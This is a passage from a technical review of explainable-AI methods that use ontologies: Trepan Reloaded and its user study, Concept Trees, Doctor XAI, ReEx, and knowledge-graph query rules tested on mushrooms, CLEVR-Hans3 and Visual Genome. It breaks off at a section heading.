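A table of loan applications is much easier to connect to an ontology than a photograph because its columns already have names. Someone has to match the column "gender" with the ontology class Gender, but nobody has to mark objects first. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups added ontologies to explanation methods that already worked on tables and medical records. Some used the ontology to decide which columns a surrogate tree should test. Others used it to make up similar patients for testing a classifier, or to replace the names of important features with more general terms. Only the group that developed Trepan Reloaded, a new version of Trepan, measured whether the ontology helped people understand the explanation.

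### Trepan Reloaded

The original Trepan builds its decision tree from the tests that best separate the classifier's labels, whether or not a reader can understand them. In *TREPAN Reloaded*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019) proposed favoring features that people are likely to understand. They hypothesized that a feature is easier to understand if it corresponds to a more general class in an ontology.

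They measure generality by counting. Let sub(T) be the set of all classes and expressions that appear in the TBox T, together with the class of all things and the empty class. Let subConcepts(X) be the members of that set that are at least as specific as X, including X itself and the empty class. The information content of X is then

IC(X) = 1 − log |subConcepts(X)| ÷ log |sub(T)|

A general class has many expressions beneath it and therefore a low information content. Confalonieri and colleagues use a small loan ontology as an example, which has 13 expressions by their count. Twelve fall under Entity, the most general named class, and two fall under LoanApplicant (LoanApplicant itself and the empty class).

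IC(Entity) = 1 − log 12 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.03

IC(LoanApplicant) = 1 − log 2 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.73

(They print 0.04 for Entity, which looks like a slip.) Trepan Reloaded uses these values to reduce each feature's information gain, IG:

IG′(X) = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X)

A feature with no class in the ontology gets an IG′ of zero, however well it separates the labels.

Suppose a bank's ontology has 64 expressions. It has a class for marital status with no subclasses, a class Gender with the subclasses Male and Female, and nothing about credit history.

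| Feature | Information gain | Expressions under it | IC | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 0.40 | not in the ontology | – | 0 |
| Marital status | 0.15 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| Gender | 0.10 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.033 |

The original Trepan would test credit history first. Trepan Reloaded tests gender, which tells it least about the network's decisions.

The factor 1 − IC(X) equals log |subConcepts(X)| ÷ log |sub(T)|. The denominator is the same for every feature, so the order of the features depends only on their gains and on how many expressions the ontology has under each. Gender gets twice the weight of marital status because the ontology lists Male and Female under it. If the ontology also listed Single and Married under marital status, the two weights would be equal and marital status would rank above gender.

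Rewording the ontology can change a class's weight even when the meaning stays the same. The loan ontology states in a single line that every loan applicant is a person who has applied for a loan. An engineer could split this into two lines, one for "is a person" and one for "has applied for a loan". The combined expression would then disappear, leaving three expressions under Person instead of four, and the weight of Person would fall by about a fifth relative to classes that kept their counts.

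Confalonieri and colleagues cite a 1976 study by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others as evidence that more general concepts are easier to understand and learn. But that study is best known for showing that people find a middle level of generality easiest. For example, they call something "a chair" more readily than "furniture" or "a kitchen chair". Under the formula, the best feature would be one that corresponds to Entity, the most general concept, though few people would find that feature helpful.

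Trepan Reloaded also doesn't put general terms into the tree. It chooses among the columns the classifier already has, so a tree about coughs would still use "dry cough" and never "lung finding".

### The user study

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one small neural network on loan applications and another on records of heart patients. From each network they extracted a small, a medium and a large tree with the original Trepan, and three more with Trepan Reloaded. The small trees had at most 10 internal nodes and the large ones between 21 and 30.

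Sixty-three people took part online, 34 with the loan trees and 29 with the heart trees. After a short video about decision trees, they did four tasks without knowing which algorithm had produced which tree:

- In the classification task, they used a tree to find the label for a case that a table described.
- In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement about the tree was true, for example that a male applicant's level of education affects his eligibility for a loan.
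- In the comparison task, they saw two trees of the same size and rated which was easier to understand.
- In the "empowerment" task, they looked for an action that would change an unfavourable outcome, such as the refusal of a man with three children.

| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Average time | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
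| | Understandability rating (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Average time | 28.4 s | 21.3 s |
| | Understandability rating (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Average time | 117.5 s | 57.8 s |

All these differences were statistically significant. Finding an action that would change the outcome was by far the hardest task, and even with the better trees a third of the answers were wrong. When the researchers analysed the two domains separately, they found clear evidence of more correct answers on this task only for loans. In the comparison task, people preferred the Trepan Reloaded trees when the trees were small or medium, but for large trees the preference was clear only for loans.

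A few very slow answers probably inflated some of the average times. For classification with Trepan's trees, the standard deviation was 65 seconds, larger than the average. But the researchers also analysed the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of slow answers. The ontology still made a clear difference in that analysis.

The trees from Trepan Reloaded were also slightly simpler. On a scale combining the numbers of leaves and branches, they scored 2.63 for loans and 3.46 for heart disease, compared with 2.89 and 3.56 for Trepan. The difference doesn't seem to explain the results, because the ontology still had an effect when the analysis accounted for complexity.

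Fidelity fell slightly, from 92.75 to 92.64 per cent for loans and from 89.25 to 88.17 per cent for heart disease. The heart disease percentages correspond to whole numbers of patients out of 93, so that drop is about one patient. Confalonieri and colleagues think the improvement in understanding will be worth this loss in many applications.

### Why the trees were easier

The participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Twenty-eight had doctorates, and 47 already knew something about decision trees. Bank customers would probably make more mistakes. But every participant used both kinds of tree, so their education can't explain why they did better with one kind.

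The number of trees is a bigger limitation. Two domains and three sizes give only six pairs to compare, and the statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between individual trees. If Trepan produced two or three trees in one domain that were unusually hard to follow, all the participants in that domain would have struggled with them, and recruiting more people would not have shown that this was due to chance.

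The two kinds of tree also tested different features. The loan ontology had no classes for credit history or education, so neither could appear in the trees that Trepan Reloaded built for loans. This could have made some questions easier for reasons unrelated to generality. For example, one inspection question was about whether education affects eligibility. A participant could answer it from a Trepan Reloaded tree just by noticing that education isn't in it, but would have to trace the branches that a male applicant could follow if the tree did test education.

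The study therefore gives good evidence that people found these particular trees easier to use, but much weaker evidence that the more general features were the reason. A useful control would be to run the original Trepan without the columns that are missing from the ontology. If people did just as well with those trees, the benefit would come from having fewer features, and the formula for information content would be unnecessary.

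### What the weighting does to faithfulness

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree. Suppose a bank's network refuses an applicant mainly because of a poor credit history. Someone with a tree from Trepan Reloaded might correctly work out that, according to the tree, a higher income would lead to approval. If the applicant then got a better-paid job and applied again, the network could still refuse the application.

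High fidelity doesn't rule this out. Both kinds of loan tree agreed with the network about 93 per cent of the time, although they used different features. At least one kind must therefore leave out or misrepresent something the network relies on, unless the missing features hardly affect its output. If a network approves most applicants, even a tree that approves everyone has high fidelity.

Trepan Reloaded put gender at the top of the small loan tree, which Confalonieri and colleagues explain by its lower information content than being married or self-employed. They also suggest that such trees could help to identify bias in a classifier, and give gender as an example of a feature that might be undesirable. But if the weighting favours gender, its position at the top of a tree is poor evidence that the network relies on it. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS is similar.

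Trepan gives some protection by drawing each feature separately when it generates inputs, so a test on gender gains little unless the network responds to gender. However, the sample also includes the real training examples, whose features may well be correlated. The weighting can also move a feature with a small effect above one with a larger effect. Anyone who suspects bias could check more directly by changing only the gender in a few hundred applications and counting how many labels change.

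### A larger study with medical ontologies

In her master's thesis at TU Wien, *Improving decision trees with domain ontologies*, Llugiqi (2022) tested whether the improvements in understanding would recur. She criticised the earlier work for relying on small ontologies that the researchers had written themselves, and for using measures that are sensitive to an ontology's syntax. For the new experiments, she matched seven medical data sets with ontologies from established sources, including extracts from the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT.

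Information content did not work for the SNOMED CT extracts, so Llugiqi replaced it with a "relevance score" for each class. In three questionnaires with 234 participants in total, people on average found the trees built with this score slightly easier to understand, were more confident in their answers, and got more of them right. The trees that Trepan extracted using a high-quality ontology predicted the true labels at least as well as before.

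This result supports the general idea of letting an ontology influence the choice of features, with almost four times as many participants. It does not directly confirm Trepan Reloaded, because Llugiqi used a different formula. She also describes the gain in perceived understandability as slight.

Someone also still has to match the data's columns to an ontology. Confalonieri and Guizzardi wrote in 2023 that building a separate ontology for every data set can be prohibitive when time is short. Software can help map the columns to a large existing ontology instead, but a person still has to supervise the mapping and adjust it by hand. Confalonieri and Guizzardi still claim that Trepan Reloaded makes trees more understandable, and they list evaluating explanations with people as one of the open problems.

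### Concept Trees

*Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) also modifies Trepan to use background knowledge, but without discarding any features. It deals with correlated columns, which cause problems for trees as well as for Shapley values. If a table contains several measures of employment, a tree may test one in one branch and another in the next. A reader can easily conclude that the difference between them matters, even though the two columns are practically interchangeable.

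Renard and colleagues divide the columns into groups, which they call concepts, and allow each test in the tree to use columns from only one group. A test can still combine several conditions in the m-of-n form, but they must all concern the same concept, such as the labour market. The algorithm finds the best test it can build from each group's columns, then uses the one with the highest information gain.

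They tried this on FRED-MD, a database of 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. Its documentation already sorts the indicators into eight groups, such as housing, prices, and money and credit. These groups form about the simplest possible ontology, since they are classes with no relations between them. They also used a program to group columns with a positive or negative correlation of at least 0.9, which requires no expert. The classifier, a random forest, predicted whether unemployment would fall by combining the votes of 200 decision trees.

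| Most conditions allowed in a test | Fidelity of Trepan | Fidelity with expert groups | Fidelity with correlation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 65% | 71% |
| 3 | 72% | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 71% | 73% | 71% |

These figures varied by between 2 and 9 percentage points from one part of the data to another, so most of the differences could be chance. The largest is in the first row, where each test has one condition, so it uses only one column and can't mix groups anyway. That difference may come from the second restriction on Concept Trees, which allows a group to appear only once on any path from the root to a leaf. After a test on one labour market indicator, for example, no later test on that path can use another. Renard and colleagues suspect that this rule is too severe, and the first row supports them.

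The grouped trees look tidier because a reader can label each node "labour market" or "output and income" and read the details only if necessary. It is less clear how much the grouping adds, since eight of the nine variables in the top three nodes of the ordinary Trepan tree already came from the labour market group. Renard and colleagues report a notable improvement in readability, but they base this on economic experts looking at the trees, and nobody timed people using them or counted their mistakes.

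### Doctor XAI

An ontology can also help before any tree or rule is built, when a program generates artificial inputs to send to the classifier. Random deletions like LIME's often make little sense for a medical history. A patient with kidney failure may have four related diagnosis codes, and the record still clearly describes kidney failure after one of them is deleted.

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) uses ICD-9, a standard hierarchy of disease codes, to explain Doctor AI, a neural network that reads the codes from a patient's past hospital visits and predicts the diagnoses at the next visit. The part of a code before the dot gives the general condition, and the part after it adds detail. For example, 276 covers disorders of fluid and acid balance, and 276.4 is one particular disorder of that kind.

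Doctor XAI starts by looking for real patients who resemble the one in question. Without the hierarchy, a broken hand is as different from a broken wrist as it is from food poisoning, because all three simply have different codes. Panigutti and colleagues therefore compare two codes c₁ and c₂ by a measure called Wu–Palmer similarity. If L is the most specific category that contains both codes, R is the root of the hierarchy, and d counts the steps between two points, then

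similarity = 2 d(L, R) ÷ [ d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2 d(L, R) ]

Suppose category 276 lies three steps below the root. The codes 276.1 and 276.2 are each one step below that category, so their similarity is 6 ÷ (1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Two codes that share only the root have a similarity of 0. The program uses these values to calculate how different two visits are, and then how different two whole histories are, even if one patient had more visits than the other.

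Next, it alters the histories of the most similar patients by removing whole categories. Panigutti and colleagues give the example of a patient with four visits:

- Visit 1: 276.1, 276.2
- Visit 2: 276.4, 530.1
- Visit 3: 507, 530
- Visit 4: 276.2, 530.19

If the program picks 276.4, it removes every code that begins with 276. The first visit is then empty, and the others contain 530.1, then 507 and 530, then 530.19. Removing the patient's seven different codes individually could give 2⁷, or 128, versions of this history, most of which would leave part of a condition in place. Removing the three categories as wholes gives only eight versions, and each shows what happens when certain conditions are entirely absent.

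Doctor AI labels all the altered histories, and Doctor XAI trains a decision tree on the results. An ordinary tree can't take a sequence of visits as input, so the program turns each code into a number. It adds 1/2 if the code occurs in the last visit, 1/4 if it occurs in the visit before that, 1/8 for the one before that, and so on. In the original history above, 276.2 occurs in the first and last of four visits, so its number is 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625. The explanation is the path that the patient's own history follows through the tree, written as a rule.

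Panigutti and colleagues compared the method with two simpler versions on 1,000 intensive care patients. One version used the hierarchy to choose similar patients but not to alter their records, and the other did not use the hierarchy at all. Because each patient gets several predicted diagnoses, the researchers measured fidelity with an F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra diagnoses.

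| Similar patients used | Hierarchy for both steps | Hierarchy only for choosing patients | No hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

With 10 or 30 similar patients, the full method did clearly better, mainly because of how it altered the records. Using the hierarchy only to choose the patients did not help when there were 10. With 50, all three versions did about equally well.

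The comparison may make the full method look better than it is. The researchers tested each tree on made-up patients held back from its own training set, so the three versions were effectively tested on different data. Removing whole categories produces fewer and simpler variations, which may be easier to predict. A second measure, which checks whether the tree gives the original patient the same labels as Doctor AI, was 0.98 or higher for all three versions. But it counts agreement over 272 possible groups of diagnoses, and the explained prediction includes only ten of them, so a tree that predicted no diagnoses would score about 0.96.

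Doctor AI was also not very accurate on these data. Its ten most likely diagnoses included 35 per cent of those made at the next visit, whereas a list of the ten most frequent diagnoses from earlier visits included 38 per cent. Panigutti and colleagues point out that they wanted to explain the network, not to improve it, but a doctor would have little reason to act on explanations of such predictions.

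The rules themselves do not use the hierarchy's general terms. One condition in the researchers' example requires code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, to have a value above 0.12. This means that the code must occur at least once in the last three visits, and the researchers added a timeline and disease names to help readers work that out. They did not test whether doctors understand the result. In a later thesis, Panigutti studied how explanations affect healthcare professionals' decisions.

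### ReEx

ReEx (Reasoning from Explanations) adds the ontology after the features have been scored. *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj, 2021) applies it to classifiers that sort tissue samples by gene activity. SHAP can score thousands of genes, but the result is a list of gene symbols, and few people know them all. ReEx replaces the symbols with terms from the Gene Ontology, which has about 44,700 terms for what genes do and where they act.

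ReEx first averages the SHAP scores over all the correctly classified samples with a given label and selects the features with the highest averages. It then looks up the corresponding terms and moves each one up the hierarchy for as long as it stays sufficiently separate from the other labels. Suppose the important features are "wolf" and "zebra" for the label "zoo", and "cow" for the label "farm". ReEx replaces wolf and zebra with WildAnimal, and cow with Livestock. It stops there because the next term up, Animal, covers the important features of both labels.

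This version of the algorithm, called Selective staircase, lets a user set a threshold that permits some overlap between labels. The other version, Ancestry, generalises only in pairs, picking two terms with the same label at random and looking for their lowest common ancestor. It would still combine wolf and zebra but leave cow unchanged because there is nothing to pair it with.

In ReEx, Ancestry is more cautious than Selective staircase, which generalizes from cow to Livestock although the only evidence is about cows. Neither version checks how the classifier treats sheep. Labaf and colleagues allow oaks and maples to be replaced with trees only if the outputs stay the same for every possible input. ReEx has no such condition, so its terms can cover many genes that the classifier ignores.

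The researchers ran ReEx on nine sets of gene data with three kinds of classifier. They scored the results with GenQ, which is 1 minus the average information content of the terms, scaled to between 0 and 1. Here information content depends on how rarely a term applies to genes, rather than on how many expressions lie beneath it. Ancestry consistently produced terms with a higher GenQ than looking up each gene's own terms, while Selective staircase did so less consistently. Both methods greatly shortened the lists. However, GenQ measures only generality, so the root of the ontology would get the highest possible score even though it applies to everything and therefore explains nothing.

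One of the data sets contains 98 breast cancer samples of three subtypes. For the second subtype, ReEx returned these terms, joined by "and":

- ATP binding
- protein homodimerization activity
- neutrophil degranulation
- a kind of DNA-binding transcription activator activity
- sensory perception of smell

The list can't be applied to a patient as a rule, because it gives no condition that a sample could meet or fail. It therefore makes no predictions, so its fidelity can't be measured. It also doesn't show whether the genes were more or less active than usual, because the experiments used absolute SHAP scores. Protein homodimerization, in which two copies of the same protein join together, also appears in the list for the first subtype, so it doesn't help distinguish the two subtypes.

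The sense of smell is surprising in an explanation of breast cancer. It might reflect something real about the tumours or a quirk of the classifier. It might also come from looking up genes in the Gene Ontology, where each gene has about 15 terms on average, so a gene that matters to a tumour for one reason brings in all its other terms. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues write that an expert could verify such explanations within seconds, but they did not test this with experts.

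## Explanation rules computed from a knowledge graph, 2019 to 2023

ReEx moves from important genes to more general terms without checking how the classifier treats everything else those terms cover. A group at the National Technical University of Athens developed a method that does check, but only on inputs that someone has chosen and described beforehand. A program runs the classifier on these inputs, records which ones receive a certain label, and searches for a database query that returns only those inputs. The query serves as a rule about the classifier. Because the query refers to the descriptions, the inputs can be photographs or sound recordings. Part of the search is based on an algorithm that Chortaras, Giazitzoglou and Stamou published in 2019, and papers on the explanation method followed from 2021.

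### Explanation datasets and queries

Dervakos and colleagues call the chosen inputs "exemplars". An explanation dataset links each exemplar to the file that the classifier receives and to a description that uses terms from an ontology. The classifier's labels must not appear in the descriptions, or the program could explain the label "zoo" with the term "zoo". Liartis and colleagues compare the dataset to an exam that experts set for the classifier.

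Once the classifier has labelled every exemplar, the program puts those with the label in question into a set called pos. It then looks for a query that describes them. A conjunctive query is a list of conditions joined by "and". One variable, x, stands for the answer, and the others stand for anything that makes the conditions true. This is the query for images of wild animals:

q(x) = Image(x), depicts(x, y), WildAnimal(y)

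An exemplar is a certain answer to q if it meets the conditions in every situation that the ontology and the recorded facts permit. The set of all certain answers is cert(q).

The same conditions form the body of the rule "Image(x), depicts(x, y), WildAnimal(y) → Zoo(x)". A program can therefore test the rule by running its body as a query and checking the labels of the answers. Dervakos and colleagues call such a rule an explanation rule. Its body also includes the condition Exemplar(x), which restricts the rule to the explanation dataset, since nobody knows how the classifier would label other inputs.

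Concept induction has much the same goal, but it produces class expressions instead of conjunctive queries. Conjunctive queries have variables and can link several objects in one picture, but they cannot express "or", "not" or "only".

### The correctness theorem

The central theorem in the paper by Dervakos and colleagues is that an explanation rule is correct exactly when

cert(q) ⊆ pos

For the rule to be correct, every exemplar that the query returns must have the label. An exemplar with a different label would make the rule wrong, because the body of the rule would be true of it and the head would be false. If all the answers have the label, the explanation dataset contains no such counterexample.

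In the small wolf ontology, for example, the only exemplar is image a, which depicts a wolf, b. The ontology may or may not contain the axiom Wolf ⊑ WildAnimal.

| Axiom present | Label of image a | cert(q) | pos | cert(q) ⊆ pos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | zoo | {a} | {a} | yes |
| yes | not zoo | {a} | empty | no |
| no | zoo | empty | {a} | yes |
| no | not zoo | empty | empty | yes |

With the axiom, image a is a certain answer, so the rule is correct if the classifier labels the image "zoo" and wrong otherwise. Without the axiom, the query has no answers. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the rule counts as correct whatever the label is, but it explains nothing because it applies to no exemplar.

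Dervakos and colleagues' statement that the rule would not be correct without the axiom conflicts with their theorem. The theorem also doesn't quite match their formal definition, which requires a correct rule to follow logically from the ontology, the recorded facts and the labels. The rule in the last row of the table doesn't follow, because the wolf could be a wild animal even though nobody recorded this, and then image a would be an exception. Passing the query test is therefore necessary for a rule to be correct by the definition, but not sufficient.

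The definition is too strict to be useful, because almost any photograph might contain something that nobody recorded. The experiments therefore use the query test, which in effect treats whatever a program cannot infer about an exemplar as false. In the results, a "correct" rule is one that passes this test.

### Rules with exceptions

A rule can pass the test and still cover very little. A query that describes a single photograph in full detail passes as long as that photograph has the right label. Dervakos and colleagues therefore also measure recall, the share of pos that a query returns. Liartis and colleagues add precision, the share of a query's answers that have the label, and a combined score:

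degree = |cert(q) ∩ pos| ÷ |cert(q) ∪ pos|

They illustrate these scores with five patients from the cough example. Patient 1 has only a sore throat and patient 2 only breathlessness. The other three all have a sore throat, and patient 3 also has breathlessness, patient 4 a dry cough and patient 5 a loose cough. The classifier recommends medical advice for these three.

| Condition in the rule | Patients returned | Precision | Recall | Degree |
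|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat and a lung finding | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cough | 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sore throat | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Breathlessness | 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The rule about coughs is correct but misses patient 3. The rule about sore throats has one exception, patient 1, but it is still informative because its recall is 1, so nobody without a recorded sore throat got the recommendation. *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers* (Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, 2021) had already distinguished these cases. It called a query an "under-explanation" if all its answers have the label and an "over-explanation" if it returns every exemplar with the label.

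### Searching through every query

It is much easier to test a rule than to find one. The algorithm that Dervakos and colleagues describe generates tree-shaped queries. The image is the root of the tree, and each branch leads to another thing, up to a maximum depth k. At depth 1, the conditions can concern objects in the image. At depth 2, they can also concern things connected to those objects, such as the collar that a dog wears. The algorithm has five steps:

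1. List every combination of ontology classes that could describe one thing, and every combination of relations that could connect two things.
2. Draw every tree up to depth k, and fill in its nodes and branches with these combinations in every possible way.
3. Find the certain answers to each of the resulting queries.
4. Wherever two queries have the same answers, replace them with a single query that has the conditions of both.
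5. Arrange the queries in a network, with each query above those whose answers are a subset of its own.

To explain a label, the program searches for the query whose answers match pos exactly. All the queries below it in the network are also correct rules, but they have lower recall.

The fourth step limits the number of queries but favours long rules. If the exemplars that show a surfboard are exactly the ones that show a wave, the algorithm replaces the separate queries about surfboards and waves with one that requires both.

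The number of possible queries grows exponentially. For n variables, c ontology classes and r relations, it is of the order of

2^(nc) × 4^((n − 1)r)

The 4 is there because a relation between two things can hold in one direction, in the other, in both or in neither. One experiment used pictures of simple solids, with 15 terms for colour, size, shape and material and one relation, "contains". For an image and two objects, that gives 2⁴⁵ × 4² = 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion queries.

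Most of these queries have no answers, since no object is both a cube and a sphere. Adding conditions to such a query can't produce answers, so the program can skip all its extensions. Dervakos and colleagues also took shortcuts, such as ignoring queries with few answers and arbitrarily keeping one of several queries with the same answers. For every correct tree-shaped rule within the depth limit, the full algorithm is guaranteed to find one that covers the same exemplars and is at least as detailed. The researchers concede that the shortcuts may weaken such guarantees.

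### Building queries from the exemplars

Liartis and colleagues avoid generating all the queries by starting from the exemplars that have the label. Their program, KGrules-H, first adds everything that the ontology implies to each exemplar's description, so that a patient with a dry cough also has a recorded lung finding. The program can't handle ontologies that would imply infinitely many facts. It then turns each exemplar's whole description into a query, which is the most specific one that returns the exemplar. Next, it repeatedly merges the two most similar queries into a more general one. It judges similarity by how many conditions apply to each object in one query but not to its closest counterpart in the other.

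To merge the queries for patients 3 and 4, the program pairs each finding of one patient with each finding of the other and keeps the terms each pair shares.

| Finding of patient 3 | Finding of patient 4 | Shared terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | Sore throat | sore throat, finding |
| Sore throat | Dry cough | finding |
| Breathlessness | Sore throat | finding |
| Breathlessness | Dry cough | lung finding, finding |

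Anyone who has a sore throat has a finding, so the second and third rows are redundant and the program deletes them. This leaves "a sore throat and a lung finding", the rule that fits all five patients. The program did not have to try out the term "lung finding", because it was the most specific lung-related term that both descriptions shared.

If some query returns exactly the exemplars in pos, this merging method is guaranteed to find one. But the queries can grow quickly. Merging ten images with five objects each produces up to 5¹⁰ combinations of objects, nearly ten million, before the program removes the redundant ones. Finding every redundant condition is a hard problem, so the program removes only those it can detect with little computation.

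Liartis and colleagues offer two ways to limit the growth. The first discards any merged query with too many variables. The second pairs each object in one description with at most one object in the other, choosing at each step the pair that preserves the most conditions. Both methods are faster but lose the guarantee.

The program uses exemplars with other labels only after merging, to count exceptions. A merged query can therefore cover many exemplars that it should have excluded.

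### Mushrooms and coloured solids

The group first compared its programs, including KGrules from the 2022 paper, with two existing ones, RuleMatrix and Skope-Rules, which extract if-then rules from tables. The data described mushrooms by 22 features, such as the shape of the cap, and the classifier was a small neural network. The researchers measured fidelity on mushrooms they had not used to find the rules.

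| Exemplars | KGrules | KGrules-H | RuleMatrix | Skope-Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.56% | 92.70% | 94.53% | 97.01% |
| 600 | 99.41% | 99.60% | 99.43% | 98.52% |
| 4,000 | 99.72% | 100% | 100% | 96.85% |

All the methods did about equally well, but the existing programs produced shorter explanations. With 600 exemplars, RuleMatrix gave 6 rules with an average of 1 condition, KGrules gave 13 rules with 4, and KGrules-H gave 10 rules with more than 13. The mushroom descriptions contain no relations or hierarchy, so an ontology could not help. Dervakos and colleagues call their method overkill for such data.

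CLEVR-Hans3 is a better test, because its creators planted biases in it. It consists of computer-generated pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres, with three labels:

- Label 1: a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training pictures, the large cube is always grey.
- Label 2: a small metal cube and a small sphere. In the training pictures, the small sphere is always metal.
- Label 3: a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no planted bias.

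In the test pictures, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere any material. A network with 99.4 per cent accuracy on pictures with the biases reached 71.2 per cent on the test pictures. It gave label 1 to only 118 of the 750 test pictures that should have had it.

Before explaining the network, Dervakos and colleagues checked whether KGrules could recover the three definitions from the true labels. It recovered one from 20 exemplars and all three from 600. When the researchers added exemplars near the border between two labels, 43 were enough. One such exemplar, a picture with a large cube and a small cylinder, shows that the size of the cylinder matters.

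They then used 100 pictures to explain the network.

| Program | Fidelity | Rules | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGrules | 85.07% | 4 | 5 |
| Skope-Rules | 77.18% | 20 | 3 |
| RuleMatrix | 58.09% | 42 | 2 |

KGrules did clearly better with far fewer rules. Its advantage comes largely from the variables in its rules. The other programs received each picture as one long table row, so they needed a different rule for each position where a grey cube could occur. The comparison also favours KGrules because the researchers had selected the 100 pictures to give accurate explanations of the true labels. Even so, the four rules disagreed with the network on about one picture in seven.

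The KGrules rule with the highest recall for label 1 required a large cylinder and a large grey object. It hinted at the planted bias, although it did not mention that the grey object is a cube. Liartis and colleagues later used all 2,250 test pictures and got a clearer rule with KGrules-H:

large grey cube, large cylinder, large metal object → label 1

The rule had no exceptions and covered 83 of the 125 pictures that the network labelled 1. The researchers then removed one condition at a time. Without the metal object, the rule covered 93 pictures, still with no exceptions, so the search had missed a simpler and better rule. Without the colour grey, it covered 108 of the 125 but also 547 pictures with other labels.

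Among pictures with a large cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object, the network gave label 1 to all 83 that had a large grey cube and to only 25 of the other 572. Because the colour of the cube was random in the test pictures, this comparison is close to an experiment and is strong evidence that the network relied on the colour.

The network gave label 3 to 748 of the 750 test pictures that fit the label's true definition. It gave label 1 to the other two, which both contained a large grey cube.

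### Photographs of animals and deserts

Real photographs need much richer descriptions. Dervakos and colleagues took theirs from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the objects, their properties and the relations between them. The collection links these annotations to WordNet, which supplied the hierarchy of general terms. The links were made automatically and contained errors, so the researchers selected 100 photographs and corrected their links by hand.

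They explained three image classifiers and grouped the classifiers' many animal labels into "domestic", "wild" and "aquatic". For each classifier and group, they reported the correct rule with the highest recall.

| Classifier | Domestic | Wild | Aquatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | artifact, dog, something brown | something green, plant, organ | "whole", ocean |
| Wide ResNet | animal that wears an artifact | something green, plant, nose | surfboard |
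| ResNeXt | artifact, dog, something brown | ear, plant, nose | fish, structure |

The rule about an animal wearing something man-made shows how relations and a hierarchy can improve an explanation. A simpler rule for the same classifier, with an animal and a collar, was also correct but had lower recall. WordNet classes both collars and bow ties as artifacts, so the more general rule covers both. WordNet's broad categories are less helpful in the rule about the ocean, where "whole" means anything people regard as a single unit.

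The surfboard rule is that every exemplar with a surfboard got an aquatic label. Dervakos and colleagues suspect that the classifier was responding to the sea around the surfboard. If so, the rule is correct by their theorem but mentions the surfboard instead of the sea that led to the label. They report that further investigation supported the existence of this bias, but they give no figures.

The rules about noses and ears arose because the annotators had marked body parts in only some photographs, so the term "nose" partly indicates which photographs were annotated in detail. Dervakos and colleagues discovered this because the rules looked odd. They might well have missed equally patchy annotations of a less odd term, such as "grass".

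Liartis and colleagues used Visual Genome again to examine a classifier of scenes. Its two most frequently confused labels were "desert sand" and "desert road", and 273 photographs in the collection received one or the other. The rules were surprising:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An animal → desert road | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| A road and a man-made device → desert sand | 0.92 | 0.56 |

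Photographs of roads tended to get the label "desert sand", and photographs of animals, especially giraffes, tended to get "desert road". The researchers suspect that some of the training pictures were mislabeled. They also looked at heat maps of a few photographs, made with a method that covers parts of the image and has access to the network's inner layers. In several photographs, the maps highlighted the giraffes or the roads and vehicles. In another photograph with a giraffe, the dry grass seemed to matter most.

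The heat maps are a useful second source of evidence because they do not depend on the annotations. The researchers used the rules to choose which heat maps to look at, which is easier than searching hundreds of them for a pattern.

Annotations like these usually cost money, but for a collection of handwritten digits, the group generated descriptions automatically by detecting lines and recording their position, angle and length. One of the resulting rules for the digit 0 had six lines and over a dozen conditions, and became clear only when the researchers drew it. For the digit 1, the best correct rule covered only 2 of the 30 images with that label. A typical 1 is a single vertical line, but many other digits also contain one, and a conjunctive query can't specify that an image has no other lines.

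### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that a rule has no exceptions among the exemplars, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other photographs. The researchers could check further cases with the mushrooms, and the results were encouraging. Most of the rules that KGrules-H derived from 100 exemplars were too narrow and missed some mushrooms, but they never gave the label to a mushroom that the classifier had labelled differently.

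A rule is more likely to fit photographs by chance because their descriptions are so rich. The desert experiment had 1,155 ontology classes and 226 relations for only 273 photographs. Its most precise rule for "desert road" required a field, a natural object, a giraffe, a body part and a woody plant, and it covered 16 photographs. With so many terms to combine, a program can often find some description that fits one group and not the other. Liartis and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data too closely to work on new data. They would like a statistical measure of how likely a rule is to fit by chance, but think it would be hard to compute.

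More detailed annotations therefore give the program more properties to choose from, but also make it easier to find a correct rule that means nothing. An anonymous reviewer of the revised paper by Liartis and colleagues pointed out in April 2023 that an ontology with enough classes could provide a rule for every prediction. The reviewer also suggested that a rule set without exceptions might fit the classifier so closely that the rules become just as opaque.

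The choice of exemplars matters as much as their number. If an expert picks only photographs of wolves behind fences, the theorem will guarantee a rule about wolves even if the classifier responds to fences. The guarantee is useful to someone who trusts the dataset, and whoever compiles the dataset is responsible for making it trustworthy.

### Whether the classifier uses the annotations

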